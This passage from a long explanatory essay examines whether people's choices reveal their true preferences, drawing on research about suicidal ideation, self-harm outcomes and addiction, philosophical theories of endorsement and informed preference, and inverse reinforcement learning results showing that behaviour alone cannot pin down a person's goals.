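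Other groups show similar swings. *Digital phenotypes of real‐time suicidal ideation* describes 54 people with a recent suicide attempt who rated their suicidal thoughts four times a day. About a third of their ratings differed from the previous one by at least a standard deviation. *Variability and Influencing Factors of Suicidal Ideation in Adolescents* (2026) found that suicidal thoughts varied substantially within individuals among 51 young inpatients, depending partly on the time of day and physical activity.

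Suicidal thinking can also last well beyond a brief crisis. *Do Feelings of Defeat and Entrapment Change over Time?* cites research in which changes within individuals accounted for only 25% of the variation in passive suicidal thoughts, such as wishing to be dead, and 36% in active ones. The rest was due to differences between people. In *Prevalence, Onset, and Course of Suicidal Behavior Among Adolescents and Young Adults*, a German study, 66% of those who had had suicidal thoughts said the thoughts had persisted for more than a year. The same person may have both short peaks of intent and distress that lasts for years.

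The participants in the 42-day study fit this description. The median participant had had suicidal thoughts on 1,825 days, or five years' worth, and about two thirds had attempted suicide. An economist who treats an attempt as a revealed preference for death should also treat each day without one as a revealed preference for life, and there are far more of those days. People may hold back out of fear or concern for their families, so the count does not prove that they wanted to live. But an attempt can have other explanations too, and the theory gives no reason to give the hour of an attempt more weight than all the other hours.

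### What happened to people who survived

Studies that followed large numbers of people after hospital treatment for self-harm have found that most do not go on to die by suicide. If an attempt revealed a settled preference for death, we would expect most survivors to try again until they died. *Fatal and non-fatal repetition of self-harm* (Owens, Horrocks and House, 2002) reviewed 90 studies, and *Hospital Presenting Self-Harm and Risk of Fatal and Non-Fatal Repetition* (Carroll, Metcalfe and Gunnell, 2014) covered 177 papers.

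| Outcome after hospital treatment | Owens and colleagues | Carroll and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Non-fatal self-harm again within 1 year | 16% | 16.3% |
| Death by suicide within 1 year | 2% | 1.6% |
| Death by suicide in the longest follow-ups | about 7% (over 9 years) | 4.2% (10 years) |

These risks are high compared with those in the general population, but more than nine in ten people had not died by suicide a decade or so later. Non-fatal repeats are probably more common than hospital records show. Carroll and colleagues found a one-year repeat rate of 13.7% in studies that relied on hospital admissions and 21.9% in studies that asked patients.

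The figures need careful interpretation because both reviews covered self-harm in general. Carroll and colleagues included patients whether or not they had meant to die, and the survival of someone who never wanted to die is not evidence about whether a wish to die lasts. Harvard School of Public Health's *Attempters’ Longterm Survival* partly addresses this problem. It reports similarly low rates of later suicide in studies limited to medically serious attempts, though one 37-year follow-up found a rate of 13%. It also notes that most people who die by suicide in the United States had made no earlier attempt. Follow-ups of survivors leave out these people, whose wish to die may have been more settled.

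People who survive a suicide attempt are not always glad to be alive. Henriques, Brown and colleagues (2005), in *Suicide Attempters' Reaction to Survival as a Risk Factor for Eventual Suicide*, used interviews with 393 patients admitted to a Philadelphia hospital after an attempt between 1970 and 1975. The interviews took place within a day or two of admission. About 36% of patients were glad to be alive, 43% were ambivalent and 22% wished they had died. A preference ordering can't represent the largest group well. Ranking living and dying equally would treat these patients as indifferent, but the choice does matter to someone who is torn.

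Over the next five to ten years, eight of the 85 patients who had wished they had died died by suicide (9%), compared with 12 of the other 308 (4%). What patients said therefore helped predict their later risk, although the estimate is imprecise because there were so few deaths. Still, about nine in ten of those who wanted to die just after an attempt had not died by suicide by the end of the study.

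The follow-up studies are good evidence that a suicide attempt is a poor predictor of what a person will later choose. They cannot show that the wish to die was a mistake when the person had it. Survivors may have received treatment, left a violent home or found work, and a person whose life has improved can reasonably want something different. Saying that the later view corrects the earlier one, rather than just replacing it, requires a normative assumption, as it did for the drinker who prefers whisky at night and sobriety in the morning. The assumption is easier to defend for suicide because death rules out every later choice, whereas the drinker can choose again the next day.

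### Taking the wish seriously

Some self-destructive acts are more deliberate than the averages suggest. In *Characteristics of non-suicidal self-injury and its associations with gender minority stressors*, a survey of transgender and gender-diverse adults in Hungary, 114 of the 136 people who had self-injured wanted to stop, but 22 thought they had never wanted to. About half acted within an hour of feeling the urge, while a fifth could wait more than a day. Some people also endorse behaviour that is destroying them, as can happen in anorexia.

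The number of people with a settled wish to die is harder to establish. Of the 105 adults in the 42-day study, only 15 reported the same level of intent throughout, and all 15 answered zero every time. But someone with a firm plan to die may be unlikely to sign up for six weeks of surveys, so the study cannot rule out that such people exist.

Relief is also a real reason for self-harm. If someone injured themselves to get relief, an observer who thought they wanted the injury itself was mistaken, but this does not show that the person wanted nothing or could not think. Many may be choosing the only relief they know, like the drinkers who Scott Alexander expects would accept a healthier way of coping. Taking away the means without easing the distress would ignore the preference for relief that their behaviour revealed.

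People with suicidal thoughts can be fairly accurate about themselves. In *Do people know how suicidal they will be?*, Coppersmith, Jaroszewski and colleagues (2024) asked 94 adults each night to predict how they would feel the next day. They predicted their suicidal intent exactly on 57% of days and their suicidal desire on 35%, although many of the correct predictions of intent were probably predictions of no intent. When they were wrong, they more often overestimated how bad the next day would be. The errors were small on average, which suggests that a suicidal person's account of their own mind has some value as evidence.

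An observer who treats every wish to die as a symptom risks reasoning in a circle, like the economists Samuelson complained about. The observer takes the wish as evidence of illness, then uses the illness to dismiss the wish, so nothing the person says could count against the diagnosis. People who expect this response have less reason to say what they feel, and listeners lose a warning. In *Does a Suicide Attempt Change Your Outlook on Life?*, on the mental health website HealthyPlace, a survivor writes that they were neither grateful to be alive nor in less pain after an attempt, and warns others not to assume that survivors are glad. The survivor also came to see that a doctor had been wrong and that they could be treated.

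## What a person's true preference could be

Anyone who stops judging what people want by their behaviour needs another standard. People's own statements are too vague, because they say different things on different days and may not know what they want. Philosophers and economists have proposed more exact standards. A true preference might be a desire the person approves of, what they would want if they knew more, or whatever their choices consistently favour.

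### Approving of a desire

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt separated desires to do something from desires about one's own desires. A smoker who wants a cigarette has a first-order desire. If she also wishes she did not want it, she has a second-order desire. Frankfurt was most interested in second-order volitions, his term for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves a person to act. He illustrated the difference with a doctor who treats people addicted to narcotics and would like to know how craving feels. The doctor wants to desire the drug but does not want to take it.

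Frankfurt imagined three people with the same physical addiction, all of whom inevitably take the drug. The unwilling addict wants both to take it and to abstain, and struggles unsuccessfully to act on the second desire. The wanton addict may have the same two desires but does not care which one prevails. The willing addict is delighted to be addicted and would try to revive the craving if it began to fade.

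If a true preference is a desire the person endorses, the unwilling addict truly prefers to abstain and the willing addict truly prefers the drug. The wanton addict has no true preference between taking the drug and abstaining. Frankfurt was writing about free will and what it is to be a person, so anyone who uses endorsement to measure welfare goes further than he did.

All three addicts would leave the same record of drug purchases. But if someone offered them a pill that permanently removed the craving, the unwilling addict would take it and the willing addict would refuse it. So, as with commitment, an observer can find some evidence of endorsement by looking at choices about the craving as well as choices about the drug.

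Endorsement doesn't always identify a true preference. Someone whose second-order desires conflict may never settle on one, and many people who half want to quit seem to be in this position. Frankfurt also accepted that people can form second-order volitions on a whim, and it is hard to see why a volition formed that way should outrank a strong desire.

### Valuing and desiring

In *Free Agency* (1975), the philosopher Gary Watson objected that Frankfurt's second-order volition is just one more desire. A person could be as indifferent about which of their second-order desires wins as the wanton addict is about the drug, and adding a third order raises the same question. Frankfurt had argued that a person can end the series by committing decisively to one desire. Watson thought this arbitrary because it amounts to refusing to go further.

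Watson looked instead at where a motive comes from. To value something is to judge it good, and people can desire things without judging them good. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. He assigns the injury no value at all, not even a small one that other considerations outweigh. On Watson's account, a person's values are the principles and aims they would put forward, in a cool and honest moment, as making up a good, fulfilling and defensible life.

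A craving gives a person some reason to act, since leaving it unsatisfied is unpleasant. But Watson points out that this is a reason to get rid of the craving, which can be done without satisfying it. For a smoker who sees nothing good in smoking, a fully effective nicotine patch would work as well as a cigarette. Another smoker may value a cigarette after dinner and regret losing the craving. Watson allows for this, noting that people value many activities, such as eating, partly because they have an appetite for them.

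It can be hard to tell what someone values. Watson notes that a desire can make a person think its object worthwhile, but only while the desire lasts. Guilt is not a reliable sign either. Someone brought up to think divorce wicked may feel guilty about leaving a marriage that they now see no reason to continue, and a smoker may feel guilty only because other people disapprove. Watson still holds that if a person were never inclined to act on a supposed value, even in suitable circumstances, that would be evidence that they did not hold it.

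*Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* objects that Watson has only moved the regress from desires to values. Unless we have some reason to believe that people evaluate themselves correctly, it is unclear why their cool judgements should take precedence over their desires, since a calm and honest person can still be wrong about the facts.

### What a better-informed person would want

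In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi defines a person's informed preferences as those they would have if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. A man with pneumonia may ask for medicine B because he wrongly believes that it works better than medicine A. His informed preference is for A, even though his actual preference is for B. Harsanyi argues that welfare economics should use informed preferences.

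Harsanyi treats drug addiction as a test case, and does not assume that every addicted person would stop if they knew the facts. Addicted people have reasons to stop, such as their health, work and family life, and reasons to continue, such as euphoria and avoiding withdrawal. Harsanyi lets the person's own considered judgement decide which they truly prefer. If someone decides after careful thought to quit, and shows that they are serious by seeking medical help, then quitting is their informed preference even if they seldom resist the drug. Someone who decides with equal care to continue has an informed preference for continuing. Most people dying in pain would presumably choose to stay on their painkillers, but Freud refused strong ones in his last illness because he wanted to think clearly.

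Harsanyi's example of a heavy smoker, Jack, shows how revealed preference can go wrong. Jack has decided that the pleasure of smoking is not worth the risk and has asked a doctor for help, but he still usually smokes when he feels the urge. His desire to smoke may be more intense than his desire to quit, and he usually acts on it. But if he could choose which desire to satisfy, he would choose the desire to quit. Harsanyi uses the word "preference" only for this kind of priority. An economist who looks only at Jack's purchases would therefore mistake the desire he usually acts on for his preference.

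Better information does not remove every suspect preference. A neurotic person may prefer to wash their hands dozens of times a day even while knowing that their hands are clean. Harsanyi also excludes such preferences, which he calls spurious, and says that the washing is contrary to the person's true preferences at a deeper level. He is probably right about most such people, but the theory was supposed to explain what this deeper level is.

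Full information about a drug may also be impossible to get without changing the person who has to judge it. Someone who has never taken heroin doesn't know what the euphoria is like, and someone who has taken it many times may want it too much to judge it fairly.

*Utility, informed preference, or happiness* argues that Harsanyi did not go far enough. If economists may correct preferences that rest on false beliefs, they should also correct irrational ones, such as caring too little about one's future welfare, until happiness is the only standard left. An economist who accepted this would no longer defer to the person at all. On this view, if painkillers would have made Freud happier, his choice to refuse them so that he could think clearly would have been a mistake, however well he understood it.

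### An idealised adviser

In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton proposed a version of the informed-preference theory that suits addiction better. He asked what a fully informed and rational version of a person would want the actual person to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

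Asking what a person's idealised self would advise, rather than what it would do, takes account of the person's weaknesses. A perfectly rational drinker could enjoy one glass of wine and stop, and so might choose to have one. But the same idealised drinker would know that their actual self never stops at one, and would advise them to stay out of the bar.

In Railton's theory, the adviser is a fully informed version of the person whose concern starts from that person's own desires, so the advice will not necessarily be to abstain. The willing addict's adviser might tell him to carry on. The theory is also hard to apply in practice because nobody can interview the adviser. Two doctors who disagree about whether a patient should aim for abstinence or lighter drinking can each claim that the patient's better-informed self would agree with them.

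In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applied a similar idea to humanity as a whole, as a goal for a very powerful AI system. His proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, is roughly what people would want if they knew more, had more time to think, were more like the people they wish to be, and had developed together for longer. The system would act only where these extrapolated wishes agreed. The condition about who people wish to be makes the result depend on which desires they endorse. An unwilling addict wishes to be someone without the craving, so the extrapolation would leave the craving out.

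Yudkowsky also worried about "distance", meaning how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. A drinker might accept that they would want to stop if they had seen a scan of their liver. They would have much less reason to accept a conclusion that depended on decades of hypothetical personal growth.

### What the choices agree on

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to do without a true preference. They argue that choices can guide policy simply because they are choices, whether or not any coherent aim lies behind them. Because a person's choices can conflict, Bernheim and Rangel propose ranking one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available.

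In symbols, a choice situation (X, d) consists of a set of available options X and a condition d, such as the time of day or the order of a menu, that may affect what the person does but should not affect what counts as good for them. C(X, d) is the set of options the person is willing to pick. Then x beats y, written x P* y, if

y is not in C(X, d) for any situation (X, d) that counts and in which both x and y are available.

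This ranking can never contain a cycle. If A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A, a person offered all three could not pick B because A is there, C because B is there, or A because C is there. But they have to pick something, so the cycle is impossible. The ranking also never overrules a choice that counts, since nothing on a menu can beat an option the person picked from it. Any criterion that ranked more pairs of options would have to overrule at least one such choice.

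Suppose someone dependent on heroin can abstain, inject with a clean needle or inject with a used one. When calm, they rank the options in that order. When a cue has triggered a craving, they rank the clean needle first, the used needle second and abstaining last. In each state they choose the available option they rank highest. The criterion's implications depend on which choices count.

| Choices that count | Abstaining or a clean needle? | A clean needle or a used one? |
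|---|---|---|
| All of them | No ranking | Clean needle |
| Only those made when calm | Abstaining | Clean needle |
| Only those made after a cue | Clean needle | Clean needle |

The bottom two rows come from the same person and conflict on whether to use at all, so the criterion doesn't settle that question when every choice is included. It can still be useful because it ranks a clean needle above a used one without anyone having to decide which state to trust.

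### Deciding which choices to exclude

To rank using against abstaining, an observer must exclude one set of choices. Bernheim and Rangel mainly propose excluding a choice when evidence other than the choices themselves shows that the person failed to take in information about their options. Suppose someone picks x when they hear two options described, and y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was too dark to read in, the first choice is the better guide. Bernheim and Rangel cite the evidence behind their cue-triggered model of addiction as grounds for excluding choices made in the presence of drug cues. Without hard evidence, they would still let an observer treat a choice as provisionally suspect if reasonable people would agree that the circumstances made it hard to take information in. They also explore using coherence as a ground, which would exclude decisions made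 in stages and keep those settled all at once.

Asking a person which of their choices should count does not resolve a conflict between an earlier plan and a choice in the moment. Bernheim and Rangel point out that the question must be asked in advance, at a distance from the reward. The answer is therefore one more choice made in a calm state. Watson's objection to Frankfurt applies here too, with choices in place of desires. Paying for sobriety can show that a person sincerely wants to be stopped, but not that their calm choices should override the others.

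Counting how often a person holds each preference doesn't settle which one is true, because the result depends on what is counted. A smoker may intend every day this month to refuse next month's cigarettes, so counting days favours quitting. But they may have a craving on most of the occasions when they actually decide whether to smoke, and counting those occasions favours smoking. Bernheim and Rangel add that a person might decide best under conditions that are rare.

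It is also hard to decide what the options are. Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger as part of a person's circumstances, so eating when hungry and eating when full are different outcomes. If craving is like hunger, someone who smokes only when they crave a cigarette has made no conflicting choices. To separate circumstances from mere conditions of choice, Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if somebody else made the decision. A car's colour would stay the same, for example, but the time at which the owner chose it would no longer matter in the same way. Craving fits both categories, because a smoker would still feel it if a nurse controlled the cigarettes, but it would not influence the nurse's decision.

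### Is there a rational agent inside?

Economists who exclude choices as mistakes often go on to reconstruct the coherent preferences of an assumed rational agent inside the person. Infante and colleagues object that the person's errors are taken to need a psychological explanation, while nobody explains how this inner agent thinks or why its preferences should be coherent.

In one experiment, workers chose a free snack to be delivered the following week. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. The time of day when someone chooses seems a poor reason to want a Mars bar the following week, but this doesn't show that the Mars bar was a mistake and an apple was the true preference. Similarly, students who had been given a mug asked a median of $7.12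 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12, and neither group was obviously the irrational one.

Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are clear. If energy companies sell the same gas and electricity at different prices, a customer who pays more than necessary has probably made a mistake. There is an objective ranking of the tariffs to compare with the customer's choice, but no such ranking exists for apples and Mars bars.

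Some cases of addiction are more like the energy tariff example than the snack example, because the person supplies the standard for judging the choice. The man who rushed out to buy heroin believed at that moment that it would be disastrous, so an observer can say he made a mistake by his own judgement without imagining a second agent inside him. The critique is stronger when someone thinks whisky is worthwhile at night and regrets it in the morning. Claiming that the drinker held the morning view all along, and that the craving hid it, assumes what needs to be proved.

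Thoma calls the critique powerful and describes the problem its targets try to solve, which is how welfare economics can measure people's welfare without paternalism when their choices regularly break the standard axioms of rational choice. *'On the Econ within'*, a reply to Hausman by Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), acknowledged that Hausman did not fully endorse the approach they were attacking. *The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a defence that relies on structural rationality, which usually means coherence among a person's attitudes, rather than on a hidden process of reasoning. This avoids assuming an inner agent, but coherence alone may not pick out one answer. A drinker who wants to stop and also wants to drink could become coherent by giving up either wish.

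### When the calm self is wrong

Most of these proposals give special weight to calm reflection, but calm people make mistakes too. A woman may plan to give birth without pain relief and then ask for it in labour. Few people would say that the plan was her true preference and that the pain distorted it. She may have learned in labour what she could not fully imagine beforehand. Someone with chronic pain might resolve on a good day to give up opioids because they have forgotten how bad the other days are. Evidence of such errors could therefore justify excluding the calm choices.

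Anorexia is a harder case because what a person wants when calm may not conflict with what they crave. Many people with anorexia are ambivalent or want to recover, but some endorse starving themselves and count thinness among the things that matter most to them. On Frankfurt's account, this second group resembles the willing addict. They may hold the same view for years, even at their calmest, so Watson's account could treat thinness as one of their values. If they consistently refuse food, Bernheim and Rangel's criterion ranks refusing above eating unless someone shows that the choices are suspect.

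Informed preference helps if a person with anorexia is wrong about the facts, such as their size or the danger they are in, but some understand both. Starvation can also impair thinking and mood, which is better evidence of error than other people's alarm at the wish. A doctor could ask whether the person still endorses starving once they are better nourished. If they do, none of these theories gives grounds for calling them mistaken, unless the doctor labels the preference spurious, as Harsanyi does with compulsive washing.

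One view is that starving is bad for someone whatever they prefer. The philosopher Tim Scanlon, whom Harsanyi criticises, argues that people desire things such as friendship because they see that these are good, and that desiring them does not make them good. Harsanyi replies that friendship would have no value in itself to creatures with no wish for company. Scanlon's view gives a more straightforward answer for anorexia, but it lets someone other than the patient decide what is good for them. Harsanyi can point out that nearly everyone wants health and close relationships, and that starving puts both at risk, but he would still have to let the patient decide how much those desires matter.

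The willing addict approves of his addiction and has no conflict to resolve, so his addiction is not evidence that he prefers anything else. One could object that the drug produced his approval. That would be a good reason to doubt his approval if he had hated the idea before he started and would hate it again after a month without the drug. If he would still approve after that month, the objection is much weaker.

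### Parfit's drug

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit described a case that tests the assumption that people are better off the more of their desires they satisfy. Someone offers to inject you with an addictive drug. From then on, you will wake every morning with a very strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it becomes very painful if you do not satisfy it within an hour. You will always have plenty of the drug, the injections cause no pleasure or harm, and the rest of your life will go on as before.

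Suppose welfare is the total strength of the desires a person satisfies. If an ordinary day is worth 20 and the desire for the injection has a strength of 10, accepting the offer raises every day to 30. Yet hardly anyone would think their life had improved by half, and most people would refuse the offer.

The desire in this example is real and the person always satisfies it, so the problem does not come from mistakes or weakness of will. If a seller created such a desire and charged to relieve it, people would willingly buy every morning. An economist who counted each purchase as a gain would conclude that the seller had made them better off.

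Once someone is addicted, however, each injection does benefit them, because it prevents pain. A person in withdrawal may be better off with the drug than without it that morning, as revealed preference implies, even if they would have been better off never needing it. Parfit's own remedy was to count people's preferences about their lives as a whole, and most people would prefer a life without the daily injection. This remedy is close to endorsement and shares its difficulties, since the willing addict might prefer his whole life with the drug in it.

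### Two smokers

Rosa, another heavy smoker, buys as many cigarettes as Jack does. She knows the risks, enjoys smoking, has never tried to quit and would turn down a pill that removed the craving. Their purchases are the same, so on the ordinary reading both prefer to smoke.

| Standard | Jack | Rosa |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement (Frankfurt) | Quit | Smoke |
| Values (Watson) | Quit, if this is his judgement and not just guilt | Smoke, if she thinks it worthwhile when calm |
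| Informed preference (Harsanyi) | Quit | Smoke, if she has weighed the risks |
| Idealised adviser (Railton) | Quit, and keep cigarettes out of the house | Depends on what she would want for herself with full information |
| Unambiguous choice, all choices counted (Bernheim and Rangel) | No ranking | Smoke |
| Unambiguous choice, cued choices excluded | Quit | Smoke, if she also chooses it when calm |

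Nearly every standard therefore separates Jack from Rosa, and those that give an answer for Jack all imply that he should quit. The standards differ more in which facts would change their answers. If Rosa knew the statistics but had never believed that they applied to her, her informed preference might be to quit, even though she endorses smoking now. If she had never considered whether she approved of her craving, she would be a wanton in Frankfurt's theory, which would then give no answer.

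Rosa may also change her mind and, at 60 with damaged lungs, wish she had quit at 30. Harsanyi measures satisfaction at any time by the preferences the person has then, so he could say that smoking was right for her at 30 if she had understood the risk and accepted it. Her later regret would show that judgment to be wrong only if it revealed something she had failed to appreciate at 30. If only her priorities had changed, someone would still have to decide whether to side with her preferences at 30 or at 60.

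## What a learning algorithm can infer from a smoker's behaviour

Jack and Rosa buy the same number of cigarettes. A program that learns from behaviour may have little more than their receipts, which do not show the facts that distinguish the two smokers, such as Jack's visit to a doctor. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the branch of machine learning that tries to infer an agent's goals from its observed actions. It represents those goals as a reward function, a numerical statement of how much the agent values each outcome or action. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the opposite direction, starting with a reward function and searching for behaviour that earns a high total.

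Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in 2000, partly because many goals are hard to write down. It is easier to show a robot how to scramble an egg than to write a formula for a good one. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application, in which Google Maps used 110 million trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved route quality by 16–24%. Many smokers, unlike most travellers, would not endorse the choices they made, and the standard method has no way to register this.

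### How lapses turn into liking

An IRL algorithm needs an assumption about how people get from goals to actions. The usual one is noisy rationality, on which the probability of an action rises with the exponential of its value, including its future consequences. For two options, this is the formula that Ruiz and colleagues fitted to their participants' card choices. Solving it for value gives

V(smoke) − V(abstain) = (1/β) × ln(P(smoke) / P(abstain))

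where β measures how closely choices follow values and ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose β is 1 and someone who is trying to quit gives in on 15 of 20 occasions. The algorithm infers that smoking is worth ln 3, or 1.1 units, more to them than abstaining. If they give in on 18 of 20 occasions the next month, the estimate doubles to 2.2, even if the only change was more stress at work.

This formula assumes that a person picks the worse of two options less than half the time, however noisy their choices are. An algorithm that uses it must therefore infer that anyone who gives in on most occasions values smoking more than abstaining.

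Economists and computer scientists arrived at the formula separately and interpret the noise differently. In the economists' version, people always do what is best for them, so a lapse is a good decision made for reasons the observer cannot see. Some IRL researchers treat the noise as error, so a lapse is a random mistake. Neither interpretation accounts for a craving that biases choices in the same direction every time.

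The result also depends on what counts as a choice. The person who has five urges a day and resists each with 99% probability gets through only 22% of months without using. An algorithm that treated each urge as a choice would give abstaining an advantage of ln 99, or 4.6, while one given a single entry per month would give using an advantage of 1.3.

A close fit to the data doesn't show that an algorithm has inferred what a smoker likes. Rawat and Rust point out that an analyst can fit any behaviour perfectly by setting the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. A smoker who lights up 90% of the time gets a reward of −0.1 for smoking and −2.3 for abstaining, but these rewards only restate how often the smoker does each.

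### Donuts and the vegetarian cafe

One remedy is to give the algorithm a more realistic model of the planner, the process (rational or not) that turns a person's goals into actions. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for people who have false beliefs and people who discount hyperbolically. Its motivating example is someone who smokes every day but regrets it and wishes to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour well and still fail to identify what they value.

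Their algorithm considers many possible agents, each with its own goals, beliefs, discounting and noise, and weighs them by Bayes' rule:

P(agent | actions) ∝ P(actions | agent) × P(agent)

In words, an agent becomes more credible the better it predicts the observed actions and the more plausible it was beforehand.

Evans and colleagues tested this on a small map with donut shops and a vegetarian cafe. Each restaurant has an immediate and a delayed utility, so a donut can be tempting up close and still be worth less overall than a meal at the cafe. A naive agent who prefers the cafe takes the shortest route to it, comes to a donut shop on the way and goes in. A sophisticated agent foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

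In one case, the agent ate at the donut shop twice and at the cafe once, taking the long route to the cafe. The algorithm assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the cafe. A version that did not allow for inconsistency over time inferred a preference for donuts and could explain the detour only as noise.

One detour can outweigh two donuts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a donut lover would make each donut visit with probability 0.9 and take the detour with probability 0.02. The probability of all three trips is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.02, or about 0.016. For a tempted cafe lover who would make each donut visit with probability 0.6 and take the detour with probability 0.1, it is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.036. If the two types were equally likely at the start, the person is now more than twice as likely to be a tempted cafe lover as a donut lover. A smoker who walks home the long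 way to avoid the tobacconist provides the same kind of evidence.

Evans and colleagues also showed the three trips to 50 people, and 54% thought the agent preferred the cafe. They present this as agreement with the algorithm, but the margin of error was 7 percentage points, so people may have been evenly split. In another experiment, 120 people who had already seen two trips suggesting a preference for the cafe gave their highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. When 71 others wrote their own explanations without having seen those two trips, they mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation.

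Agreement with human judges is also a limited test because there was no real diner whose goals anyone could check. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard is a priority for later work.

### Two systems, one of them in charge

Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, gives the person two reward functions instead of one. System 1 is fast and automatic, and assigns a reward of 1 to a donut and 0 to a kale smoothie. System 2 is slower and reflects the person's goal of keeping to a diet, so it assigns −1 to the donut and 1 to the kale. System 2 makes the decision, but overruling system 1 reduces its reward by ψ. Choosing the donut therefore yields −1 and choosing the kale yields 1 − ψ, so the person eats the donut if ψ is above 2.

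Overruling system 1 is easier when the snack is for tomorrow, because system 1 discounts the future more steeply than system 2. With discount factors of 0.6 for system 1 and 0.99 for system 2, the threshold below which a person's ψ leads them to choose kale rises from 2 for a snack today to 3.3 for one tomorrow. Someone with a ψ of 3 therefore eats a donut today but orders kale for tomorrow.

Peysakhovich simulated two-system agents on a grid and ran ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) on their movements. The algorithm inferred that the agents liked donuts, because those that started near a donut ate it. IRL with the correct model of the two-system planner inferred that only system 1 liked donuts. When that model was slightly wrong, IRL sometimes made the same mistake as the ordinary version, even with plenty of data and the true discount rates.

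An assistant that relied on ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) would give these agents donuts when, by system 2's standards, they would be better off with nothing. Peysakhovich openly assumes that system 2's goals are the person's true goals. The simulated walks cannot test this assumption, because they would look the same if the person really wanted to enjoy their food and system 2 were a leftover anxiety about dieting.

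### Would a cure settle it?

Even without a bias, the same behaviour can have more than one explanation. Suppose a smoker is always in one of two states, craving or calm. Calm turns into craving after one period. During a craving, smoking brings calm in the next period, while holding out leaves the craving in place. The smoker gives each period half the weight of the one before. Here are two possible reward functions:

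| | Relief: craving is unpleasant | Pleasure: cigarettes are enjoyable |
|---|---|---|
| Smokes during a craving | −2 | 2 |
| Holds out during a craving | −2 | 0 |
| Is calm | 0 | −2 |

On the relief account, a cigarette's only value is that it ends a craving. On the pleasure account, a cigarette is worth 2 units and the wait for the next one is worth −2. When all future consequences are counted, smoking is better than holding out by two thirds of a unit on both accounts, so both predict the same choices.

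If a treatment ended a craving after one period whether or not the person smoked, smoking would lose its whole advantage on the relief account, but its advantage would grow to 2 on the pleasure account. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general theorem that behaviour in one environment cannot rule out any adjustment of this kind, which shifts value between states. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can remove the ambiguity, apart from a constant added to every reward.

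New environments would help less with Bob, a long-term smoker who would carry on even if a treatment that worked for everyone were available. He may enjoy smoking, but he may also be in denial about the harm or convinced that he would start again whatever he did. The pill that separates willing from unwilling addicts would class Bob, like Rosa, as willing, and the theory that he values smoking would keep predicting his behaviour in new situations. Most people would still not want his assistant to offer him cigarettes at random moments.

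One could argue that Bob prefers to smoke but wrongly believes he prefers not to, and that he disowns the preference because he dislikes it. A desire can indeed be real even if the person regrets it. But this argument relies on defining a preference as whatever moves Bob to act, and an assistant would still have to decide whether to serve that preference or Bob's view of how he should live.

### Any behaviour fits any goal

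Bob's case illustrates a general result. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner. Let π be what the person would do in every possible situation, and suppose that the observer already knows π. The observer must then work out which of the pairs satisfying p(R) = π produced it.

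For any behaviour π and any reward function R, some planner outputs π when given R. To prove this, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it is given. Then p(R) = π for every R.

Nobody would propose that planner as psychology, but nothing in the behaviour rules it out. Suppose Bob smokes whenever he has a craving and never otherwise. Each of these pairs predicts exactly that:

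| Planner | Reward function | What follows about Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke at every craving and at no other time, whatever the goals | 0 for everything | Nothing matters to him |
| Take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever Bob does, 0 for anything else | He always does what he most wants |
| Take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever Bob does, 0 for anything else | He always does what he least wants |

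The middle row is the purest form of revealed preference. Most people would say that Bob cares about his health but cravings get in the way, and that account predicts the same acts. More observation cannot show which pair is correct, because each pair matches everything Bob would do in any environment. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be.

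A wrong guess about Bob's reward function could lead to a large loss. Whatever an assistant does for him, some reward function compatible with his behaviour would make the loss at least half as large as that from the worst possible mistake.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They show that the pairs in the table are about as simple as any pair can be.

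The argument starts with the simplest pair of planner and reward function that fits Bob's behaviour, whatever it is. Running that planner on that reward function gives his behaviour, π. A short extra instruction, such as "do this whatever the goals", then turns π into the first pair in the table. If the simplest pair takes a million bits to write and these two extra steps take 200, the first pair in the table needs at most 1,000,200 bits. The same reasoning applies to the other two pairs.

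Simplicity also fails to distinguish a goal from its opposite. We can reverse the sign of every reward in the sensible account of Bob and have the planner reverse it back before acting. In this version, Bob wants to be ill, but his planner pursues the opposite of what he wants, except when a craving interferes. His behaviour is the same, and the program is only a few instructions longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible account is much more complex than the pairs in the table. A full account of someone's biases would need a lot of numerical detail, such as how much an irrelevant number shifts what they will pay for chocolate and how much for wine. Philosophers and economists have also looked for a simple rule that separates goals from mistakes and have not found one.

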